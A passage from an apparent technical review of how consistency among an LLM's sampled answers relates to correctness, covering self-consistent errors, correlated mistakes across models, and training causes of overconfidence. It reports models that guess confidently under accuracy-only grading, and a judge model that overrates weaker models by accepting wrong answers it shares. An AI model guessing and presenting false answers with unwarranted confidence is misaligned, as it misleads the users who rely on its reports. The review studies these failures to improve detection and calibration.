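*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It measures what a signal from the reasoning adds beyond the entropy of the answers. It tests five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, on eight question sets, five of which consist of mathematics problems.

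Their method draws five solutions and asks the same model which of two is better, for four pairs that connect all five solutions. A statistical model turns the four judgments into a ranking distribution $\pi$, which gives larger shares to solutions the model prefers. The method repeats this with five random sets of pairs and computes

$$U_{\text{across}} = H[\bar\pi] - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}H[\pi^{(m)}]$$

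where $\bar\pi$ is the average of the five distributions. The average entropy that the formula subtracts is a separate score, within-trial ambiguity, which is high when the model rates several solutions about equally. $U_{\text{across}}$ is high when the ranking changes from one trial to the next.

An example with two solutions and two trials shows the difference. If one trial gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other reverses them, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69. Each trial has an entropy of 0.33, so $U_{\text{across}}$ is 0.37. If both trials give 0.5 and 0.5, $U_{\text{across}}$ is 0, because the model rates the two solutions as equal in both trials.

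On MATH-500, answer entropy had an average AUROC of 0.785 over the five models, compared with 0.635 for $U_{\text{across}}$. Adding the two raised the average to 0.814 and improved the result on every model. $U_{\text{across}}$ alone was much weaker than answer entropy, but it contained some information that answer entropy lacked.

The definition of an unreliable question favours answer entropy. Chaudhury and colleagues call a question unreliable unless all five samples are correct. If the five answers differ, at least one must be wrong, so answer entropy identifies such questions almost automatically. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, it had an AUROC of 1.00 for all five models. If the software recognises equal answers, the ranking can improve the result only on questions where every sample gives the same answer. A test of whether one particular answer is correct would give the ranking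 more opportunity to improve or worsen the result.

The benefit also depended on the task. On HotpotQA, adding the ranking signals made selection worse for the two strongest models. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions accepted fell from 0.839 to 0.742 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by almost 0.05 for DeepSeek R1. Chaudhury and colleagues found that the model rated right and wrong solutions to these questions almost equally, and suggest that the solutions differed mainly in style. HotpotQA is one of the three open-ended sets in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, so this result supports the complaint that the benchmark used questions poorly suited to explanations.

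Another result from Chaudhury and colleagues favours counting answers over measuring chain agreement. On mathematics problems, within-trial ambiguity tended to be higher when answers were correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, its correlation with accuracy was 0.42, compared with −0.37 for $U_{\text{across}}$. They interpret the positive correlation as a sign that several good solutions can compete. A score that penalises different routes to the same answer would assign low confidence to some of these correct answers.

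On mathematics problems, explanations did better than counting answers in Liang and colleagues' tests of their propagation score, though those are the developers' own figures. Counting also has difficulties with problems that need long reasoning. Ou and colleagues asked the smallest Qwen3 model in their study to answer GSM8K questions without any reasoning, and nearly all its answers were wrong. Deg and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.46, no better than chance, compared with 0.70 on TriviaQA. Counting answers is informative only if the model has some way to reach the right one.

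The same model's results on programming tasks suggest another limit. Deg had an AUROC of 0.55 there, while a score based on the average token probability reached 0.64. Programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing one character can alter what a program does. An entailment classifier trained on ordinary sentences is unlikely to recognise either case, and counting answers requires a reliable way to tell when two are the same.

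## The case that consistency is not evidence of correctness

Even if software could always tell when two answers mean the same thing, counting matching answers would show only what the model tends to say. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only confirm that it is the most likely. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that methods for catching false statements "detect consistency, not correctness". The same objection applies to explanations, because a model can repeat a bad reason in every sample.

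### How often a wrong answer is unanimous

Suppose a model confuses Mercury's year with its day so often that it answers the planet question with Mercury in 90% of samples. The chance that five samples all give that answer is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. If the model gives it in 99% of samples, the chance is 95%.

| How often the model gives the wrong answer | All 5 samples agree on it | All 15 agree | All 50 agree |
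|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of samples | 59% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 99% of samples | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 99.9% of samples | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95% |

In the first row, fifty samples will almost certainly include an answer other than Mercury, but this hardly helps because Mercury still wins the vote with an answer agreement of about 0.9.

Agreement among a model's samples is evidence of correctness only if the samples all agree more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 80% of questions, and that answer appears in 99% of samples when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Five matching samples then raise the chance that the answer is correct from 80% to 87%. If the model is just as consistent when it is wrong, the chance stays at 80%. The dispute is therefore about how consistent models are when they are wrong, which researchers can measure.

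### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined and counted self-consistent errors. They had the model answer once at temperature 0, then 15 more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if the 15 later responses all have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

The definition of a self-consistent error is strict. A wrong answer that the model gives in 90% of samples would meet it only 21% of the time, so most self-consistent errors are probably answers the model gives almost every time. The count also depends on the temperature. At 1.0, the same model's answers would vary more, so fewer of its errors would qualify.

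Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models were therefore more accurate, but repeated sampling would miss a greater share of their remaining mistakes.

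The researchers then checked how well existing scores detect each kind of error. For each model and question set, they built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent and another whose wrong answers were all inconsistent. The two test sets matched in their numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. A probe is a small classifier trained on marked answers to predict correctness from the model's hidden states.

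| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy does worst, but the definition almost guarantees this. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of about 0, the lowest possible value, so no correct answer can look more certain. If all these errors have an entropy of exactly 0 and a share $t$ of the correct answers do too, those pairs tie and every other pair is in the wrong order:

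$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}t$$

If 92% of the correct answers were unanimous, the expected AUROC would be 0.46. The measured values ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two question sets. They don't follow the formula exactly, partly because Tan and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten samples rather than 15. The definition also overstates how well semantic entropy detects the other errors, since every inconsistent error involves some disagreement.

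The other scores don't count samples, so their drops are more informative. Token probability is still closely related to consistency, because an answer the model gives nearly every time tends to have a high probability. The probe has no such direct link, but it also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79, and on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.89 to 0.83. A model's hidden states therefore retain some sign of an error even when every sample repeats it. Using that sign requires access to the hidden states and a set of answers marked right or wrong, preferably on the same kind of question.

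### Agreement in newer models

Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 on questions with short answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied somewhat newer models on harder questions. He analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

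On GPQA, the full-size GPT-4.1 had an answer agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. The model was wrong in 52% of all cases, so keeping only the high-agreement answers reduced the error rate by only about four percentage points. The error rate in the remaining cases works out to about 65%.

Agreement was a better sign of correctness when the model reasoned first. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, high-agreement answers were wrong 39% of the time without chain of thought and 28% with it, while the error rate at lower agreement was about 60% either way. Ding considers the overall improvement in the signal marginal. But the full-size model's prompts didn't ask for chain of thought, so the 48% figure may be too pessimistic for samples that include explanations.

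These results suggest that consistency is some evidence of correctness, contrary to the strongest version of the objection. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, though it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison, probably because wrong answers can be spread across about a thousand numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA.

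On multiple-choice questions, some of the agreement between a model's repeated answers may depend on the option's letter rather than the option's content. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and the content of its most common answer stayed the same for only 35% of the questions. Repeating a question with the options in the same order can't reveal this dependence on the letter.

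The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, which makes the figures less certain. Ding therefore repeated part of the study with known model versions, using 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini, with an average agreement of 0.89 compared with 0.82, but both models answered 48% of the questions correctly.

He also drew ten samples per question from three Claude models. High-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus was the most consistent, with high agreement on 88% of questions, but it was slightly less accurate than Sonnet (58% against 63%). With only 48 questions, that ordering could be due to chance, but all three models had a substantial error rate on high-agreement answers.

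Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and Althoubi found that this makes their wrong answers more alike. His measure is the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$C$ is the share of pairs of wrong samples that give the same answer. If four of six wrong samples give one answer and two give another, $C$ is (12 + 2)/30 = 0.47. When Althoubi switched on reasoning in the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, $C$ rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. It rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five question sets. Reasoning might have removed the easy problems and left only those with one tempting wrong answer, so he also compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and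 without reasoning. $C$ still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancel for voting. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to eight achieved about a quarter of the possible gain in accuracy with or without reasoning. A confidence score has fewer errors to catch in a reasoning model, but the model's samples are more likely to agree on each error.

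### Testing explanations on unanimous answers

If explanations contain information that answers lack, that information would be most useful on questions where all sampled answers agree. A decisive test would be to keep only those questions and measure whether an explanation score separates right answers from wrong ones. Answer agreement is 1 for every such question, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and any higher AUROC for the explanation score must come from something other than answer agreement.

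The stable explanations method can tell unanimous questions apart only when some explanations leave a little probability for other options, because poor explanations don't lower its score by themselves. The average entailment score might be a better signal, because it would fall if all the explanations were poor. Chain agreement can also vary among unanimous questions, but it would give a high score to five samples that all made the same mistake about Mercury.

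*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) comes close to this test with medical questions. It studies a system that samples eight answers, each with a rationale. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence and tries again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B as the main model, the first eight answers agreed on 59% of the MedQA questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous votes (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous votes were wrong.

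The researchers' first signal compares the rationales. Software extracts the concluding claim from each one, and an entailment classifier estimates the probability $e_{ij}$ that claim $i$ entails claim $j$. The score averages the weaker direction over all pairs:

$$\text{RSE} = \text{mean}_{i<j}\ \min(e_{ij},\, e_{ji})$$

The name "rationale semantic entropy" is misleading because the score rises when the rationales agree. Wang and colleagues expect a model that has learned the answer to cite the same mechanism each time, and a model with a shared misconception to produce a new justification in each sample.

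A model's explanations can agree because they share a misconception. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges sampled explanations into a graph, describes a question about whether Alice is related to Bob under a tax statute. Eight of twelve explanations assumed that Alice was the taxpayer, and all eight reached the same wrong answer. Explanations for the same answer can also differ widely. In the same paper, alternative lines of reasoning that reached the consensus answer shared a median of only 29% of their merged steps with the consensus reasoning. Using only the concluding claims avoids some of this variation but leaves out the steps where a mistake may have occurred.

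The second signal tests whether a vote changes in the face of opposing evidence. The model writes search queries for evidence supporting other answers, the system retrieves documents, and all eight candidates answer again after seeing them. The prompt asks them to consider the challenge but lets them keep their answers. The score is the share that keep the original answer. It doesn't measure the stability of explanations, although a model with a sound explanation should more easily reject a bad challenge.

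When challenged, wrong consensus answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for correct ones. A change is therefore a sign of error, but most wrong answers did not change. Correct answers also greatly outnumber wrong ones, so if these rates applied to the 746 MedQA votes, the challenge would change about 14 to 27 wrong answers and 21 to 36 correct ones.

Wang and colleagues report that a score combining features of the whole process had an AUROC of 0.696 on MedQA and 0.704 on medical questions from MMLU-Pro. The final level of agreement had an AUROC of 0.512 on MedQA. The combined score draws on a registry of 34 features, including how the vote changed and what the system retrieved, so these figures don't show how much the rationales contribute.

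When a rule based on the two signals was applied to unanimous votes, it answered 55% of the questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. At those rates, it would answer about 413 of all 746 questions, with 37 errors. It would withhold the other 333 answers, of which 63 would be wrong and 270 right. Withholding 333 answers at random would remove about 45 errors, so the signals help, but the rule also withholds many correct answers. The rule was meant to guarantee statistically that the error rate would be at most 15%, a limit the unanimous votes already met on average.

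Chaudhury and colleagues provide indirect evidence on mathematics. On MATH-500, adding the instability of the model's rankings to answer entropy raised AUROC from 0.785 to 0.814. If their software recognised when answers were equal, answer entropy could fail only on unanimous errors, and an AUROC of 0.785 implies that these made up about 43% of the questions they counted as unreliable. If the whole gain came from unanimous questions, the added signal would have an AUROC of about 0.57 on them, only a little better than chance. That signal came from the model's preferences between solutions, so the result is only weak evidence about scores based on matching steps or entailment.

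Neither study isolates the similarity of full explanations, but there are enough unanimous MedQA votes to do so. With 100 wrong answers and 646 right ones, an AUROC near 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a modest signal from chance.

### Explaining every option before judging

Ordinary sampling also works poorly when a model is consistently wrong. A model that gives the wrong answer 99% of the time will rarely write an argument for the right one, so there is little to weigh against the mistake. Li and colleagues' "Think Twice" method (T3 in Wang and Zhang's benchmark) addresses this by making the model argue for every option, including those it would never choose.

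The model writes these arguments separately and then judges them together. For the planet question, it would compare the argument that Mercury circles the Sun in 88 days with the argument that Jupiter turns once in ten hours, and might then distinguish the length of a year from the length of a day. But the model might also write a persuasive argument for every option, and the same model that made the original mistake also makes the final judgment.

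Becker and Soatto reimplemented the method from its published description because Li and colleagues had not yet released their code. They tested it on GPT-3.5-turbo and compared it with stable explanations.

| Question set | AUROC, Think Twice | AUROC, stable explanations | ECE, Think Twice | ECE, stable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.688 | 0.779 | 0.104 | 0.123 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.706 | 0.853 | 0.093 | 0.210 |
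| MedQA | 0.581 | 0.798 | 0.207 | 0.169 |
| MMLU law | 0.657 | 0.736 | 0.148 | 0.259 |
| MMLU physics | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.100 | 0.186 |
| Average | 0.666 | 0.800 | 0.130 | 0.189 |

In a test by the developers of a rival method, Think Twice had better calibration on four of the five sets but ranked answers less well on all five. The developers report that their CommonsenseQA results were slightly below those of Li and colleagues, and suggest that different test questions explain the gap.

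The weak ranking seems to conflict with Wang and Zhang's benchmark, where the same method had the highest AUROC on TruthfulQA, averaging 0.858 over four newer models. Much of the difference may come from the final prompt, which asks the model to state probabilities. GPT-3.5-turbo did this poorly. In Becker and Soatto's tests, its average AUROC was 0.619 when it listed its best guesses without first explaining the options, and 0.666 when it first argued for every option. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, a similar prompt without the explanations had an AUROC of 0.800, about 0.06 lower than with them. On this comparison, the explanations helped by a similar amount in both studies, but the newer models started from a much higher AUROC.

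MedQA was an exception for GPT-3.5-turbo, where AUROC was 0.594 without the explanations and 0.581 with them, perhaps because the model couldn't distinguish a sound medical argument from a plausible one. Both studies also pool all errors in their results, so neither shows whether the method catches self-consistent errors. The method is also harder to apply to open-ended questions, because someone or something has to supply the candidate answers. A model that gives one wrong answer almost every time may not list the right one among its alternatives.

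### Consulting a second model

Another remedy is to ask a model that may not share the mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B. They used this difference to improve their probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe learns to predict correctness from the second model's hidden states. The final error score combines the two probes:

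$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, with Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on TriviaQA instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The second model only has to read one answer, so this takes much less compute than drawing many more samples.

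The next table shows which second models helped most with Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The larger models helped most, perhaps because they more often knew the right answer. But even the smaller ones helped, and at each size the Llama model helped slightly more than the Qwen model, which suggests that using a model from a different family also matters. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the second probe alone did nearly as well as both together. A user could therefore check a model whose hidden states are unavailable, as long as the second model's hidden states are available and there are marked answers to train the probe on.

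Methods that need only text compare the models' answers directly. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes one such method, SAC3, which rephrases the question and also checks the answers against those of other models. According to Tan and colleagues, such comparisons require 10 to 20 extra responses per question.

### How often models share their mistakes

A second opinion is most valuable when the two models make different mistakes, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often make the same ones. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the second, where most questions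 have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%.

The 60% and the 9.6% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started with one model's errors, so there was no overlap when the other model was right, gave a different wrong answer or varied between samples. Open questions also allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a third measure. It takes all pairs of samples from two models in which at least one sample is wrong, and computes the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

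Suppose the first model is wrong on 30% of questions, the second on 20%, and both on 12%. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both get wrong, they share a wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions. That is 24% of the questions the first model gets wrong and 19% of those at least one model gets wrong.

Someone using a second model as a check needs to know how often the answer is wrong when the two models agree. In this example, both models are right on 62% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.2%, so about 10% of agreed answers are wrong, compared with 30% of the first model's answers overall. If the models made their mistakes independently and chose at random among three wrong options, the rate would be about 3%. A second model is therefore still useful when errors are correlated, but treating its answer as independent evidence would understate the error rate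 of agreed answers by a factor of about three.

The benefit may shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even after accounting for whether the models share a developer or an architecture. The 9.6% figure, which comes from one pair of 2024 models, may therefore not apply to today's strongest systems. When Kim and colleagues had one model judge another, the judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

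Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Haiku both answered 15 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). The figures were 10 of 14 (71%) with Sonnet and 6 of 12 (50%) with Opus. The rate expected by chance, allowing for each model's preferred letters, was between 27% and 38%. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. GPT-4.1 was also confident in the shared errors, with an average answer agreement of about 0.85, so neither more samples nor a second model would reliably expose them.

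Adding many more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer didn't always win the vote.

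Some of this overlap may come from flawed questions. Ding notes that a few GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. All four of his models got the same six questions wrong, and on one of them every model chose D where the key has B. If the key is wrong, the study counts a shared correct answer as a shared error. The same fault would inflate the number of self-consistent errors, since a model that gave the right answer in every sample would be marked wrong each time.

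## Why models stay overconfident in wrong answers

Flawed answer keys explain some apparent errors, but models also repeat plainly false answers, and ignorance alone would not cause that repetition. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, but anyone who sampled several answers would have seen that they disagreed.

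A model is overconfident when its confidence scores are higher than its accuracy. On a single wrong answer, overconfidence can show up as a high stated probability or as samples that all agree. Researchers have proposed several causes, only some of which would leave signs of doubt in the samples.

### Falsehoods learned from text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, whether or not the text is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training text makes it likely. The paper contrasts this with an ordinary failure to learn, such as when GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that learned its training text better would make fewer multiplication mistakes, but it would also reproduce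 popular misconceptions more accurately.

TruthfulQA tests models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

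Two checks suggest that the misconceptions themselves caused the errors. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was not the main problem. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the average truthfulness. If the individual answers were equally stable, sampling explanations for reworded questions, as Tanneru and colleagues do, wouldn't expose these errors.

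Suppose 70% of the passages on a subject repeat a false claim, the other 30% correct it, and the model imitates them exactly. At temperature 1, it gives the false answer in 70% of samples, and five samples all agree on it 17% of the time. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises the false answer's share to 84% and the chance that all five samples agree on it to 43%. So a low temperature makes a popular falsehood look more certain than it did in the training text. People who repeat a false claim often repeat the usual justification for it, so the model's explanations may agree as well.

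The researchers tested their first batch of questions on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right. The 437 that remained make up more than half of the set, so the 58% figure doesn't show how truthful GPT-3 was on ordinary questions. The figure is also old, and Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions. The main results used one greedy answer per question, so they don't show how consistently a model repeats each falsehood. Tan and colleagues name misconceptions in the training data and bias from supervised training as possible sources of self-consistent errors, but they tested neither. The link between common falsehoods and unanimous wrong answers is therefore plausible but not established.

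### Tests that reward guessing

Many errors concern facts that the training text hardly mentions. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that don't exist, earlier studies agree that models fabricate more about rare concepts. *PhantomBench* itself finds that models behave similarly on rare and invented concepts.

Kalai and colleagues show why such errors are hard to avoid in a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining. They turn the model into a classifier that calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible but false texts. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the model's own rate of generating errors satisfies

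$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, and 1/365 is below 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Its error rate on the mixture is 1/2. By the bound, the model's own error rate must then be at least 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365.

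For arbitrary facts like these, they derive a rule of thumb that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

None of this forces the model to answer. It could say "I don't know", and developers could train it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right beats admitting ignorance. They propose a penalty for wrong answers and suggest stating it in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score of an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is

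$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the expected score of answering, while "I don't know" always scores 0. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
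| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published with the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

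| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it makes almost three times as many errors. If one point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. gpt-5-thinking-mini is more cautious but still overconfident in one sense, since it was wrong on 54% of the questions it answered.

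Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested a consistency check in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and each model then judged whether its two responses were consistent. The method kept the first response if they were and gave no answer otherwise. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. A check that can only withdraw answers can never raise accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy has no reason to adopt it. If each wrong answer lost one point, the check would raise a model's score as long as it withdrew more wrong answers than right ones. It would still miss any error that appears in both responses.

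The arithmetic of the scoring argument is sound, but the researchers assert how strongly benchmark scores shape training without measuring it. The argument also explains wrong answers better than it explains high confidence in them. A right-or-wrong test marks only the answer, so a model could guess and add that it is 30% sure without losing a point. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that stated confidence may rise because developers often train models on human judgments of which response is better, and people tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The paper supports this with argument and citations to earlier work but has no experiment of its own.

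### How later training concentrates probability

Pretraining penalizes false certainty. Suppose a model can't tell many questions of one kind apart, and the more likely of two answers is right on 60% of them. The table compares the average negative log-probability of the right answer, which pretraining minimizes, with the share of sampled answers that are right, which a simple form of reinforcement learning maximizes.

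| Probability the model gives the likelier answer | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Share of right answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 0.60 |

Pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, whereas a reward for correct answers is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer. If that answer is right 60% of the time, answer agreement is 1 and accuracy is 0.6. The model has become more accurate, but its samples no longer show that it was unsure. In practice, developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point, so the change is rarely complete.

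The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), whose calibration plots Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy almost exactly, with an ECE of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, the ECE rose about tenfold to 0.074, which is still lower than most of the values in Wang and Zhang's benchmark.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The first had only pretraining. The second also had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The third was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of responses people preferred relative to ones they rejected. The third version was clearly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. The paper attributes this to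 the training objective. The first two stages use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, but DPO's loss lacks this property. A comparison within one model family can't rule out other differences between the stages as the cause, but the result fits the table above.

This loss of calibration is at least partly reversible. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) measured a calibration error of 0.195 in a model after DPO. Adjusting the temperature reduced it to 0.113, and further training designed to improve calibration reduced it to 0.024. Training only to reduce calibration error brought it almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, about the level of random guessing.

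Consistency methods depend on how much a model's samples vary, which calibration plots don't measure directly. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this variety by counting a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ samples was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one sample, but fewer with a large number of samples. The training seems to have made many right answers more frequent while nearly removing others that had been rare.

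Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a hard problem in 5% of samples. A set of 100 samples will then include the right answer about 99% of the time. If training reduces the right answer's share to 0.1%, a set of 100 will include it only about 10% of the time. The most common answer is wrong in either case, but after training the samples disagree less, so the error is harder to detect. With hundreds of samples, a model is also more likely to be right by luck, which favours the more varied base models, although Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand.

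Althoubi found that wrong answers are more alike when reasoning is switched on, which suggests the same thing. Explanations may behave differently, since ordinary GRPO training hardly changed the complexity of the merged graphs in Liang and colleagues' tests. Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model settle on one answer while still reaching it in different ways. Comparing explanations could then reveal variation that counting answers would miss.

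### Rewards that include confidence

If a reward for correct answers makes models overconfident, one remedy is to reward the confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $r$ with its answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

$$R = c - (r - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 1 earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. The model gains by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its true chance of being right.

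*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence often still bunches around a few values after training with such rewards. DCPO, one method of this kind, had an ECE of 0.29 in one of the paper's tests. The paper adds a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning to give the model a better starting range of confidence. With this stage, DCPO's rank correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.98 on mathematics but only from 0.55 to 0.64 on general reasoning.

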